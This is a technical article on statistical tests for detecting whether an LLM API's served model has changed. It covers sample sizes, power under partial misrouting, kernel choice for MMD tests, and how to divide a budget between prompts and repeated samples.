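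Most of the K replies also have almost no chance of appearing. Gao and colleagues point out that usually only a few tokens have substantial probability at each position. Canonne reports a result by Valiant and Valiant that replaces K with a measure of how spread out the known distribution P is. To calculate this measure, one removes the most likely reply and the least likely ones (up to a total probability of ε/16), raises each remaining probability to the power 2/3, adds the resulting values, and raises the sum to the power 3/2. The required N is proportional to this measure divided by ε², or to 1/ε if that is larger.

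For example, with ε = 0.1, a prompt with eleven equally likely replies scores 2.87. A prompt with one reply at 90% and ten others at 1% each scores 0.32, so it needs about a ninth as many samples, even though both prompts have eleven possible replies. *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016) extends the idea to two unknown distributions, with a test that determines how many samples it needs as it collects them.

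Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues also object to using general formulas because these take P and Q as given, whereas an auditor can look for prompts with few likely replies and a large shift between them.

A one-in-three chance of a wrong verdict is far too high for an audit. Repeating the test on new samples and taking the majority verdict lowers the error rate, but reaching 1% this way takes more than 40 repetitions. *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020) proves that a single larger test needs fewer samples. When K is large, the number of samples grows only with the cube root of log(1/δ), where δ is the error rate, so going from one in three to 1% multiplies the number of samples by about 1.6. When the reference is known exactly, *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) shows that the number grows with the square root instead, and the factor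 is about 2.

If the test must accept small differences, such as those between honest deployments, and reject only large ones, the worst-case number of samples rises from about K^(2/3) to about K/log K, according to Canonne. Allowing small differences takes far fewer samples if the auditor measures the difference as the square root of the summed squared differences in probability. Chan and colleagues show that accepting distances up to ε and rejecting those above 2ε then takes no more samples, apart from a constant factor, than testing for exact equality. But this distance is small when a change is spread thinly over many replies.

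### Changes that reach only some requests

So far, every request has gone to the changed model. If the API sends only a fraction q of requests to a substitute with distribution R, the auditor samples from the mixture

Q = (1 − q)P + qR, and therefore Q − P = q(R − P).

Every difference in probability shrinks by the factor q, and so does the total variation distance. Since the number of samples depends on the square of the shift, it grows as 1/q².

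The required number of samples, N, also grows as 1/q² with the maximum mean discrepancy. Gao and colleagues define it as a squared distance between the average features of the two samples, so the mixture multiplies it by q². When nothing has changed, chance moves the estimate by an amount proportional to 1/N. The auditor therefore has to keep q²N constant to hold the signal at a fixed multiple of the noise.

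A change is much easier to detect if it produces replies the reference never gives. If a fraction q of requests is affected, and each affected request produces such a reply with probability r, the chance of seeing at least one in N replies from the API is 1 − (1 − qr)^N. This reaches 80% when N is about 1.6/(qr). N grows only as 1/q because one such reply is proof of a change, so the auditor doesn't have to measure a small shift against background noise.

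The 2025 bugs at Anthropic provide realistic values of q. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that from August 5 some Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to servers configured for an upcoming version with a million-token context window (the text a model can take into account at once). At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On August 29 a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. On Amazon Bedrock, which also offers Claude, it peaked at 0.18%.

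Anthropic does not say how much the misrouting changed the probabilities of replies. The first column of the table is for an assumed rise in the probability of a common reply from 50% to 60% on the affected servers. It gives the number of replies needed from both the API and the reference, per side, for 80% power at α = 0.05. The second column is for a fault that makes 10% of affected requests produce a reply the reference never gives. It gives the number of replies needed from the API alone, also for 80% power.

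| Requests affected | Common reply, 50% to 60% | Reply the reference never gives |
| :- | :- | :- |
| All | 385 | 16 |
| 16% (Sonnet 4, worst hour) | about 15,300 | 100 |
| 0.8% (Sonnet 4, from August 5) | about 6.1 million | 2,011 |
| 0.18% (Bedrock, peak) | about 121 million | 8,941 |

At the peak, the ten-point shift shrinks to 1.6 points. An auditor would also have to collect the 15,300 replies within about an hour, because q was lower at other times.

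These figures help explain why a fault can affect many people but barely change an average. About 30% of the Claude Code users active during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Anthropic's own evaluations did not capture the degradation that users reported. The company blames noise in the evaluations and the fact that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

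A second bug in the same weeks resembled the case in the right-hand column. From August 25, a misconfiguration on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. An outside auditor can run similar tests on the replies already collected for the main test, at almost no extra cost.

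"Never" is a strong assumption, however. If the reference gives the odd reply with a small probability p₀, the sample-size formula becomes approximately

n ≈ 7.85 × (2p₀ + qr) / (qr)².

The required n grows as 1/q while p₀ is much smaller than qr, but goes back to growing as 1/q² once qr falls below p₀. If p₀ is one in 10,000, the Bedrock case would need about 92,000 replies per side instead of 8,941 from the API.

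The auditor also has to establish from the reference sample that the reply is rare. With samples of equal size, a permutation test needs about five occurrences of the reply, all from the API, before the one-sided p-value falls below 0.05 (it is then about 1/2⁵, or 0.03). This requirement raises the figures in the right-hand column about fourfold, but they still grow as 1/q.

### When requests are not independent

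All these calculations assume that each request has an independent chance of reaching the changed model. Anthropic calls its routing "sticky" because after one request had reached a wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go to the same server. If, in the extreme case, all of an auditor's requests go to one type of server, q = 16% means an 84% chance that none of them reaches a wrong server. The power then cannot exceed about 20% (16% plus the false alarms in the remaining cases), however many replies the auditor collects.

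Spreading the requests over separate sessions reduces this problem. With ten independent sessions, the chance that at least one reaches a wrong server is 83%. If routing is sticky, it also helps to test each session separately, because a session on a wrong server shows the full ten-point shift. Each test should then use a lower α to allow for the extra tests. Anthropic mentions sticky routing only for follow-ups, so unrelated single requests may not have been affected in this way. An auditor who doesn't know how an API routes requests should still use many sessions.

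Routing can also depend on the prompt. Zhu and colleagues allow for a dishonest provider who recognises test prompts and sends them to the genuine model. For those prompts q is zero, so a larger sample does not help detect the change.

The scaling law can be applied to published results such as their simulations. They varied q from 0 to 1, measured the power with 100 API replies at each value, and averaged the results. For a 4-bit version of Gemma-2 9B, their test's average power was 0.39, which is the average it would have if power jumped from zero to 100% at q ≈ 0.61. By the inverse-square law, detecting the same substitution at q = 0.16 would take about (0.61/0.16)² ≈ 15 times as many replies, or roughly 1,500. Real power curves rise gradually, so this estimate is only a starting point for a simulation.

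### Tracing a power curve by simulation

No simple formula gives the power of a test that compares 50-token replies to 25 prompts. The auditor can estimate it by running the planned test many times on data for which the answer is known. For a model with published weights, the procedure is as follows:

1. Generate a large pool of replies from the reference model for each prompt, at the settings the test will use.
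2. Build the changed model locally, for example by quantizing or fine-tuning the reference, and generate a second pool. To represent partial routing, take each API reply from this pool with probability q and from the reference pool otherwise.
3. Choose a value of N, draw a reference sample and a simulated API sample from the pools, and run the complete test, including the calculation of the p-value.
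4. Repeat the draw several hundred times. The share of runs that report a change is the estimated power at that N.
5. Do the same for a range of values of N, plot the power against N, and read off the smallest N that reaches the target.

Gao and colleagues traced such curves from 10 to 100 replies per prompt, or 250 to 2,500 replies across 25 prompts. They ran 100 simulations for each estimate and repeated the process with ten different sets of prompts. Using several sets matters because one set may be unusually sensitive to the change. Zhu and colleagues ran 500 simulations per estimate. When the true power is 80%, the standard error of an estimate is 4 percentage points with 100 simulations and 1.8 with 500.

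The pools should be much larger than the samples drawn from them. If the auditor draws 250 replies with replacement from a pool of 250, about 37% of the pool never appears and many other replies appear more than once. This creates exact duplicates within each sample but not between the samples, which makes the samples look different even if the model hasn't changed. To check for this problem, the auditor can run the same simulation with two separate pools from the unchanged model, where the test should report a change at a rate close to α.

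For a closed model, the auditor can collect a pilot pool of replies from the API and mix in replies from a substitute, either another model by the same provider or the same model with a different system prompt. The auditor then finds the smallest fraction q of substitute replies that the test detects at each N. The resulting curve applies only to that substitute. A quantized version of the original model would probably differ from it much less, so detecting it would take more replies.

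### Mistakes that make a sample size meaningless

Reusing the pilot data in the test can produce a high rate of false alarms. Suppose an auditor tries 20 prompts on an unchanged endpoint, picks the one with the largest difference, and tests it at α = 0.05 on the same replies. The probability of a false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The pilot can guide the choice of prompts and N, but the test needs new replies on both sides of the comparison.

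Planning the test around the effect seen in a small pilot is also risky. With 50 replies per side, the estimate of a true shift from 50% to 60% has a standard error of about 10 points, so the shift could easily look like 20 points. An auditor who planned for a 20-point shift would collect 91 replies per side, which gives only 28% power to detect the true shift. The auditor should use the pilot to measure the noise and set the target at the smallest change that matters to them.

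When a test finds no change, the useful measure of its sensitivity is its power against the change that the auditor specified before collecting the data. Power calculated from the observed difference, known as "observed power", adds no information because it depends only on the p-value. In the two-reply test at α = 0.05, a p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives an observed power of 50%, and a p-value of 0.30 gives 18%. A result that is not significant will therefore always look underpowered by this measure, whatever the sample size.

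Each reply counts as at most one independent sample, however long it is, because each token depends on the ones before it. A test with 250 replies of 50 tokens therefore has at most 250 independent observations, not 12,500. Longer replies can reveal more about a change, but finding out how much they reduce N requires a simulation with replies of that length.

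## Choosing the test statistic

When an auditor sees only text, the chance of detecting a change with a fixed number of replies depends on the test statistic. Gao and colleagues ran two tests on Llama-3 8B that differed only in the kernel, the rule for scoring how similar two replies are. With the same 25 Wikipedia prompts and 250 replies, one test detected the 4-bit version of the model in 93% of trials and the other in 5%.

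### Calculating the maximum mean discrepancy

The more successful test used the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two replies have the same token:

k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the two tokens match and 0 if they don't. The auditor pads short replies with a special token up to the maximum length L, so a change in typical reply length also affects the score.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of replies within each source with the similarity between the sources:

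MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2 E[k(y, w)]

In this formula, y and y′ are independent replies from P, w and w′ are independent replies from Q, and E is the average over all possible draws. If P and Q are the same, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

To estimate the MMD from two samples of N replies, the auditor averages over the actual pairs:

estimate = [Σ k(y, y′) + Σ k(w, w′)] / (N(N − 1)) − 2 Σ k(y, w) / N²

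The sums within a sample count each pair in both orders but leave out comparisons of a reply with itself, which always match perfectly and would make any two small samples look different. With several prompts, the auditor sets k to zero for any pair of replies to different prompts, which makes the result proportional to the average of the prompts' individual MMDs.

For example, suppose a prompt asks for three words about the weather. The reference replies are "bright blue sky" and "bright clear sky", and the API returns "dark grey sky" and "dark grey clouds". If each word is one token, the scores are:

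| Pair | Matching positions |
| :- | :- |
| bright blue sky, bright clear sky | 2 |
| dark grey sky, dark grey clouds | 2 |
| bright blue sky, dark grey sky | 1 |
| bright blue sky, dark grey clouds | 0 |
| bright clear sky, dark grey sky | 1 |
| bright clear sky, dark grey clouds | 0 |

The average score between the sources is 0.5, so the estimate is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.

There are three ways to split four replies into two pairs. The other two splits each give 1 + 0 − 2 × 1.25 = −1.5. (The estimate can be negative, although the true MMD cannot.) Only one of the three splits reaches the observed value, so the p-value is 1/3.

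### Why exact matching fails on long replies

The less successful test used the exact-match kernel, which scores 1 if two replies are identical and 0 otherwise. With this kernel, the MMD is the sum of the squared differences in probability over all possible replies, Σ (P(y) − Q(y))².

Gao and colleagues also tried two older tests that rely on identical replies. The L1 test sums the absolute differences between each reply's share of the two samples, which gives twice the total variation distance between the samples. The chi-squared test uses the statistic of Chan and colleagues, which gives a difference of the same size more weight when the reply is rarer.

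All three tests fail if no reply occurs twice. In the weather example, every shuffle gives the same values as the observed split: 0 for the exact-match estimate, 2 for the L1 statistic and 0 for the chi-squared statistic. The p-value is therefore 1. Collecting more replies doesn't help until some of them are identical.

Long replies to the same prompt are rarely identical. If each token had a probability of 80%, a particular 50-token reply would have a probability of 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. A test with 25 prompts and 10 replies per prompt on each side has 4,750 pairs of replies to the same prompt, so only about 7% of such tests would contain an identical pair. A particular five-token reply would have a probability of 33%, so repeats would be common.

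The measured results fit this explanation. On the Wikipedia prompts, the exact-match test raised false alarms in about 1% of trials instead of the intended 5%, probably because the statistic was often exactly zero when the model was compared with itself. On coding prompts, where replies are identical more often, the test detected the 4-bit version in 77% of trials.

The all-substrings kernel gives credit for partial matches. It counts every run of tokens that two replies share:

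k(y, y′) = Σₛ nₛ(y) × nₛ(y′)

where nₛ(y) is the number of times the run s occurs in y. "Dark grey sky" and "dark grey clouds" score 3, for "dark", "grey" and "dark grey". The position of a run doesn't matter, so the kernel still recognises a phrase that starts one word later. Given enough replies, it can distinguish any two distributions, as the exact-match kernel can. But a 50-token reply contains 1,275 runs, and the calculation was so slow that Gao and colleagues ran only 20 simulations per power estimate instead of the usual 100. The all-substrings test needed more replies than the Hamming test to reach the same power.

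Another kernel uses the Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one reply into the other. It detected the 4-bit version of Llama-3 8B in 15% of trials, against 93% for the Hamming kernel. This may be because the kernel is exp(−distance), so two replies that are 30 edits apart score about 10⁻¹³, almost the same as the zero an exact-match kernel gives to replies that differ. Dividing the distance by the reply length first would prevent this.

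### What the Hamming test cannot see

The Hamming test compares how often each token appears at each position, and ignores which tokens appear together. This follows from another way of writing the MMD. Every kernel corresponds to a list of features of a reply, and the MMD is the squared distance between the two sources' average features. For the Hamming kernel, there is one feature for each combination of position and token, which equals 1 if the reply has that token there. The average of such a feature is the token's probability at that position, so

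MMD(P, Q) = Σᵢ Σᵥ (Pᵢ(v) − Qᵢ(v))²

where Pᵢ(v) is the probability that a reply from P has token v at position i.

Suppose the old model answers "red apple" or "green pear", each half the time, and the new one answers "red pear" or "green apple", each half the time. The two models have no reply in common, but both start with "red" half the time and end with "apple" half the time. The Hamming MMD is therefore exactly zero, and a test based on it cannot detect the change however many replies it uses. The exact-match kernel gives an MMD of 1, and a few dozen replies would be enough to detect the change.

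An ordinary change to a model is unlikely to cancel out completely, but it may partly cancel. The watermark in these experiments favours a different set of words after each preceding token. A test that averages over all the preceding tokens will therefore miss some of the bias, which may help explain why the Hamming test detected the watermark in only 54% of trials on Llama-3.1 70B. A kernel that counts matching pairs of neighbouring tokens would be a natural alternative to try.

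The Hamming kernel also depends on alignment. "Bright blue sky" and "a bright blue sky" have no matching positions, although they differ by one word.

### How power varied across models in 2024

Gao and colleagues compared the five statistics in simulations with open-weight models. Each prompt asked the model to continue a 100-character extract from Wikipedia in English, German, Spanish, French or Russian. They sampled replies of up to 50 tokens at temperature 1 and set α to 0.05. They used ten sets of 25 prompts and calculated the thresholds from 1,000 comparisons of the reference model with itself. The power was similar when they repeated some of the tests on two of the models with the permutation procedure.

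At an average of 10 replies per prompt, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% across the alterations, the highest of the five. These are its results by model:

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
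| OLMo 7B | 47% | 99% | 36% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 75% | 63% | 24% |

The median comes from the four Llama models and Mistral. Across these five models, the average power is 96% against 4-bit quantization, 77% against the watermark and 63% against 8-bit quantization. The middle value, 77%, matches the published median, which therefore seems to leave out 16-bit storage, the hardest alteration to detect. Power varies too widely in the table for an auditor to plan a test around 77%.

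The Hamming test had far less power to detect 16-bit storage (fp16), and its power grew only slowly as N rose from 250 to 2,500. Gao and colleagues conclude that fp16 and fp32 differ in ways the Hamming kernel doesn't capture well. This low power is convenient for an auditor who accepts 16-bit weights, but one who wants to detect them needs a different statistic and many more replies.

### What costs power and what restores it

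Longer replies weaken every test in the comparison. With N fixed at 250 and reply length varied from 1 to 50 tokens, the traditional tests became slightly more powerful up to about five tokens, then lost most of their power. The Hamming and all-substrings tests lost much less.

In the formula for the Hamming MMD, each token position adds noise to the estimate but adds signal only if the change alters the token probabilities at that position, so extra tokens may not help. At temperature 1, replies to the same prompt soon diverge, so late positions may add little signal. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues varied the settings of the Hamming test and used five-token replies in their main comparison by size of change. An auditor should therefore try short replies before paying for long ones.

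Comparing characters instead of tokens costs more power. Auditors often have to do this because many APIs return only the finished text, and because models with different vocabularies have no tokens to compare directly. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss to the much larger number of possible replies. Misalignment probably contributes, since one longer word near the start shifts every later letter. More replies can make up for the loss, as these results for Llama-3 8B show:

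| Unit of comparison | Replies per prompt | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Tokens | 10 | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Characters | 10 | 62% | 38% | 30% |
| Characters | 50 | 100% | 100% | 96% |

If the model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) is public, the auditor can also convert the text back into tokens. These may differ from the tokens the model produced, but the test remains valid if the auditor converts both samples the same way.

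A larger reference sample helps less than it does in the two-reply case, where exact knowledge of the old probability halves the number of API replies needed. Gao and colleagues kept the API sample at 250 replies and raised the reference sample from 250 to 10,000. The L1 test improved the most and the Hamming test only slightly.

Even in character space with 10 replies per prompt, the Hamming test detected most model substitutions in every trial. The exceptions were within the Llama family. Gao and colleagues report 75% power for distinguishing Llama-3.1 70B from a Llama-3.1 8B reference. The reverse case matters more to customers, because a provider saves money by serving the 8B model under the 70B model's name. The test caught that substitution in only 53% of trials, although it caught the 8-bit quantized version of the 70B model in 99%. The reported standard error of the 53% figure is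 zero, which suggests that it comes from a single set of prompts.

### Comparing meanings with energy distance

String kernels treat "big" and "large" as no more alike than "big" and "Tuesday". An embedding model avoids this by turning each reply into a list of numbers, a vector, so that replies with similar meanings usually get nearby vectors. The auditor can then compare the two clouds of vectors with the energy distance:

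energy distance = 2 E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

Here X and X′ are vectors of reference replies, Y and Y′ are vectors of API replies, and ‖x − y‖ is the ordinary distance between x and y. If the reference vectors were the single numbers 1 and 2 and the API's were 4 and 5, the average distance between the samples would be 3 and the distance within each would be 1, so the energy distance would be 2 × 3 − 1 − 1 = 4. Substituting −‖x − y‖ for the kernel in the MMD formula gives the energy distance.

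In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) sum the energy distances across a fixed set of prompts and compute a p-value with a permutation test. They chose the energy distance because it is easy to interpret and has no parameters to set. Each check uses 800 requests with replies of a few tokens. This is more than three times as many requests as Gao and colleagues' test uses, but far fewer output tokens.

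Leshin and colleagues altered a locally hosted model in five ways while their monitoring system, Stability Monitor, was running. The system detected a different model family, a new version, different serving software and a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit weights in Qwen2.5-14B on the first check after the change. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. These results show that the method can work, but estimating its power would require many repetitions of each change. Leshin and colleagues also report no comparison with a string kernel.

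Comparing embeddings may work better for detecting some changes than others. If quantization mostly replaces words with near-synonyms, an embedding model may give the old and new replies almost the same vector and hide the change. A new system prompt that alters the content of the answers should be easier to detect.

### Classifiers and features of style

Another option is to train a classifier to tell reference replies from API replies. The auditor trains it on part of the replies and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the model hasn't changed, the classifier can do no better than guess. *A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity* (2025) compares its own method with others, including this classifier two-sample test, MMD and a test of the topics in each text.

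The drawback is that replies used to train the classifier cannot also be used to test for a change. If the auditor has 250 replies from each side and holds back half for the test, the classifier trains on 250 replies, drawn from 25 different prompts, and labels the other 250. Under the normal approximation, its observed accuracy must exceed about 55% for significance at α = 0.05, and its true accuracy must be about 58% for 80% power. A classifier is more attractive when the auditor has many replies or can train it in advance on a known alteration.

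*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) instead measures linguistic and psycholinguistic features of each text and tests whether their distributions differ. The method distinguished between language models, including Llama 3 70B and five OpenAI models, which is usually easier than distinguishing a model from its quantized copy. Unlike a Hamming score, however, stylistic features can give a developer some idea of what has changed.

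### Benchmark accuracy as a test statistic

An auditor can also reduce each reply to a single feature, whether it is correct. Chauvin and colleagues tested this approach with 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra from MMLU. Their statistic is the average absolute difference between the two samples' accuracy on each question:

S = (1/m) Σₓ |aₓ − bₓ|

where aₓ and bₓ are the shares of correct replies to question x. This is more sensitive than comparing overall scores. If the new model gains one question and loses another, its score stays the same but S increases. S still misses a change from one wrong answer to another.

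On TinyChange, the accuracy test achieved an average ROC AUC of 0.878, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' Hamming test. With an AUC of 0.9 as the standard for good detection, the accuracy test could detect the removal of a sixteenth of a model's weights, while the Hamming test could detect a removal only when it reached half.

This result does not show that accuracy is the better statistic, because the two tests had different budgets and temperatures. Both used 10 replies per prompt, but the accuracy test had 100 prompts and the Hamming test had 25, so the accuracy test used four times as many replies. Its prompts were also longer, and it cost more than twice as much at GPT-4.1 prices. The accuracy test used a temperature of 0.1, and the Hamming test used 1.

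In 2026, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues compared the two tests more fairly by varying the settings of both and including versions at temperature zero. They used nine models and extended TinyChange to much smaller changes. This time the Hamming test detected fine-tuning better than the accuracy test. At temperature zero, its average AUC was 0.61 when hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year and 0.88 when they cost $67. Which statistic does better therefore depends on the prompts, the temperature and the changes to be detected.

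### What later work does to the ranking

Gao and colleagues' ranking still holds for the task they studied, comparing long replies at temperature 1 on prompts chosen without regard to sensitivity. Their test remains a standard baseline. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reproduced it with 25 prompts and 10 replies per prompt to identify which model another model was derived from, but cautions that the methods it compares have unequal budgets. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that the test had low power on smaller quantized models, which casts doubt on how well it works in general but does not show that another text-only statistic would do better. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, the rank-based uniformity test needs the reference model's scores, so an auditor who has only text cannot use it.

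The ranking changes when only a few replies are likely. The best text-only method in the 2026 comparison used the total variation distance between samples of first tokens, and it reached an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year. This distance is half the L1 statistic, which loses most of its power on 50-token replies. With border inputs and one-token replies, only a few outcomes are likely, so the samples contain many repeats.

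*AgentProv* (2026) uses exact matching for the same reason. It audits models that can call outside tools, such as a search engine, and records only which of a few options the model chooses. Its statistic is the squared distance between the two samples' shares of each option, so with enough replies it can detect any difference in how often each option is chosen.

The MMD itself might also be improved. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) divides it by a quantity that depends on how concentrated each distribution is. With the same kernel and sample sizes, this version had more power than the ordinary MMD for all four kernels tested. Those kernels compare vectors of numbers, so the gain may not carry over to the Hamming kernel on text.

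Trying several statistics requires no extra API calls, because the auditor can calculate all of them from the same replies. The safest approach is to compare them on simulated changes and choose one before collecting the test data. An auditor who instead runs three tests and reports a change if any of them rejects H₀ should use a significance level of α/3 for each, which reduces power somewhat if one of the three would have been enough.

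## Dividing the budget between more prompts and more samples per prompt

An auditor with a budget of N = 250 replies can send one prompt 250 times, 250 prompts once each, or something in between. For a test that compares replies prompt by prompt, as the Hamming test does, the best split depends on how many prompts the change affects. If it shifts the replies to all of them, a few prompts with many repeats give the most power. If it shifts the replies to only some, a test with few prompts may miss the change.

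### Why repeats are worth more when every prompt reacts

Suppose a test estimates the MMD separately for each of m prompts, using n replies per prompt on each side, and then averages the m estimates. When nothing has changed, chance moves each estimate by an amount proportional to 1/n. Averaging m independent estimates divides this noise by √m:

noise ∝ 1 / (n√m)

Let δ be the average true MMD across the prompts. Since n = N/m,

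signal / noise ∝ δ × n√m = δ × N/√m.

With N fixed, the ratio falls as the auditor adds prompts. With 25 prompts, it is a fifth of its value with one, and the auditor would need five times as many replies to make up the difference.

This is a derivation for small effects, not a published result about model equality tests. A large effect adds a second source of noise, proportional to √(δ/N). This noise is the same however the budget is split, so the number of prompts matters less.

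*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar law for testing whether rewording a prompt changes the verdicts of an LLM judge, a language model that compares two answers. With m combinations of test item and wording and n calls for each, the smallest effect the test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/(n√m). The paper also shows that no other test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Going from 1,920 combinations with n = 4 to 912 combinations with n = 16 roughly doubles the number of calls but cuts the smallest effect the test is guaranteed to detect by two thirds, from 0.0226 to 0.0073. Spending the extra calls on more combinations would cut it by only about a quarter.

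### What changes when only some prompts react

Prompts usually differ in how well they reveal a change. Gao and colleagues detected an 8-bit version of Llama-3 8B in 11% of trials with English Wikipedia prompts and in every trial with French ones.

If 30% of the available prompts react and the auditor picks m prompts at random, the chance that none of the chosen prompts reacts is 0.7ᵐ. That is 70% with one prompt, 17% with five and about 0.01% with 25. If none reacts, the test can report a change only by false alarm.

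The table shows the test's power for three ways of dividing 250 replies among prompts. As in the earlier colour example, each prompt has only two possible replies, "blue" and "green", which are equally likely before the change. The test statistic is the squared difference in the share of "blue" replies, averaged over all prompts, and the significance level is α = 0.05. The figures are chi-square approximations, averaged over the random choice of prompts.

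| Prompts that react | Share of "blue" at those prompts | 1 × 250 | 5 × 50 | 25 × 10 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| All | 50% → 60% | 61% | 36% | 17% |
| All | 50% → 70% | 99% | 95% | 73% |
| 30% | 50% → 60% | 22% | 13% | 8% |
| 30% | 50% → 70% | 33% | 42% | 21% |
| 30% | 50% → 80% | 34% | 68% | 49% |
| 30% | 50% → 90% | 34% | 80% | 78% |
| 30% | 50% → 100% | 34% | 84% | 93% |

When every prompt reacts to the change, using a single prompt is always best. When 30% react, the best number of prompts rises from one to five and then to 25 as the shift grows. With a single prompt, the auditor can detect the change at most about 34% of the time, because 70% of the time the chosen prompt doesn't react. With five prompts, the limit is 84% however many replies the auditor collects, because sometimes none of the five react. With 25 prompts, this limit practically disappears, but ten replies per prompt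 are enough only if the change is large.

For the smallest shift, using one prompt works best, but a 22% detection rate is too low to be useful. The auditor needs a larger N or prompts whose outputs are more likely to change.

An unlucky choice of prompts does more harm in monitoring than in a one-off audit. When monitoring, the auditor normally sends the same prompts at every check, so if a change doesn't affect the responses to any of them, the auditor will miss it every time.

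### Statistics that pool one number per reply

The advantage of repeats disappears if the test turns each reply into a single number, such as a score for correctness, and pools the numbers from all the prompts. Suppose a change raises the average score by μ, and scores for a single prompt vary with a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two samples' averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/N), so for a given list of prompts the signal-to-noise ratio is

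μ√N / (σ√2),

which contains neither m nor n. Repeats gain nothing, while extra prompts protect against an unlucky choice, so n = 1 can be the best design. Zhu and colleagues use it in their rank-based test.

However, pooling can miss changes that cancel out across prompts. If the score rises at half the prompts and falls by the same amount at the other half, the pooled average does not change. A test that squares the difference at each prompt before averaging would still detect the change. If that test relies on the MMD, though, it cannot use n = 1, because measuring the similarity within a sample takes at least two replies to the same prompt.

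Experiments on related problems show both patterns. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) divided 500 replies from Qwen3-4B equally among 1 to 100 prompts, and using more prompts consistently reduced the error of its watermark estimate. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) studies how many annotators should rate each item in a dataset. On two datasets, metrics sensitive to the whole distribution of ratings reached significance with only 1,000 ratings in total, but they needed 40 to 100 ratings per item. Neither experiment tested for a change in a model, so they support the general reasoning but don't provide values of m and n for an auditor to use.

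### What the experiments on model APIs found

Gao and colleagues varied the number of Wikipedia prompts from 1 to 100 and found that the Hamming test's power rose with the number of prompts. They kept the average at 10 replies per prompt, so the total rose from 10 replies to 1,000. They conclude that users benefit from testing many prompts together as long as the sample grows in proportion.

This result doesn't show how to split a fixed budget. With n fixed, the signal-to-noise ratio grows as √m, so power should rise with m even if every prompt is equally sensitive to the change. The same formula suggests that extra money may be better spent on more samples per prompt. Starting from 25 prompts with 10 samples each, raising the samples to 50 per prompt multiplies the ratio by five. Using the same number of replies to raise the prompts to 125 multiplies it by only about 2.2. Settling the question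 for long replies would require an experiment that varies m while holding the total number of replies, N, constant.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues compared splits at the same cost, using one-token replies to border inputs. Sampling 5 prompts 10 times each detected changes better than sampling one prompt 50 times. Several other combinations also did well, and the researchers chose 5 prompts with 3 samples each to balance accuracy and cost.

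This is consistent with the derivation, even though border inputs are chosen because they are likely to react. When a border input does react, its replies often change completely, as in the last row of the table, where more prompts are better. Suppose two tokens each come up half the time before a change, and only one of them comes up afterwards. On an unchanged endpoint, 15 identical replies to one prompt (1 × 15) would occur by chance once in 16,384 tries, and three identical replies to each of five prompts (5 × 3) once in 1,024. If every prompt reacts, 1 × 15 therefore gives stronger evidence, but 5 × 3 is already strong enough for most purposes and might still detect the change if one of the prompts does not react.

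The comparison also favoured five prompts because Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues kept 50 reference replies for each prompt, which gave a five-prompt test 250 reference replies and a one-prompt test 50. The extra replies cost almost nothing in monitoring, but not in a one-off comparison, where both samples have to be paid for.

### Keeping the counts equal and the replies independent

The auditor should send each prompt the same number of times. In Gao and colleagues' formal definition, each request picks its prompt at random, so a prompt that averages 10 replies out of 250 will typically get between 7 and 13. Differences in these counts between the two samples add noise to the statistic. With equal counts, the permutation procedure should shuffle labels only among replies to the same prompt. Shuffling across prompts would make the counts unequal again and set the threshold too high.

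Repeating a prompt is useful only if the model generates a new reply each time. Gao and colleagues noted in 2024 that Fireworks AI disclosed using semantic caching, which stores replies and reuses them for similar requests. If a provider answers 50 identical requests from a cache, the auditor pays for 50 replies but gets only one observation. A run of identical replies at temperature 1 may indicate caching, especially if the replies are long.

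### These prompts or the whole workload

So far, the auditor has only needed to show that something has changed. Any fixed list of prompts can do this, however unusual, because a real difference on one prompt proves that the endpoint has changed. Repeated samples of the same prompt strengthen the evidence that the difference is real.

A customer may instead want to know how much the change affects the thousands of requests that their own software sends. The auditor should then draw the test prompts at random from those real requests. With a thousand replies to one prompt, the auditor can measure the change on that prompt very precisely but learns almost nothing about its effect on the others.

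Suppose the auditor wants to estimate the average change in accuracy. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true change from one prompt to another, and σ the standard deviation of a single reply's score. The variance of the estimate is about

τ²/m + 2σ²/N.

Repeats reduce only the second term. With τ = 20 percentage points, σ = 50 points and N = 250, the standard errors are:

| Split | Standard error of the average change |
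| :- | :- |
| 1 × 250 | 20 points |
| 5 × 50 | 10 points |
| 25 × 10 | 6 points |
| 250 × 1 | 5 points |

With five prompts, the standard error would stay at about 9 points even if the auditor collected an unlimited number of replies.
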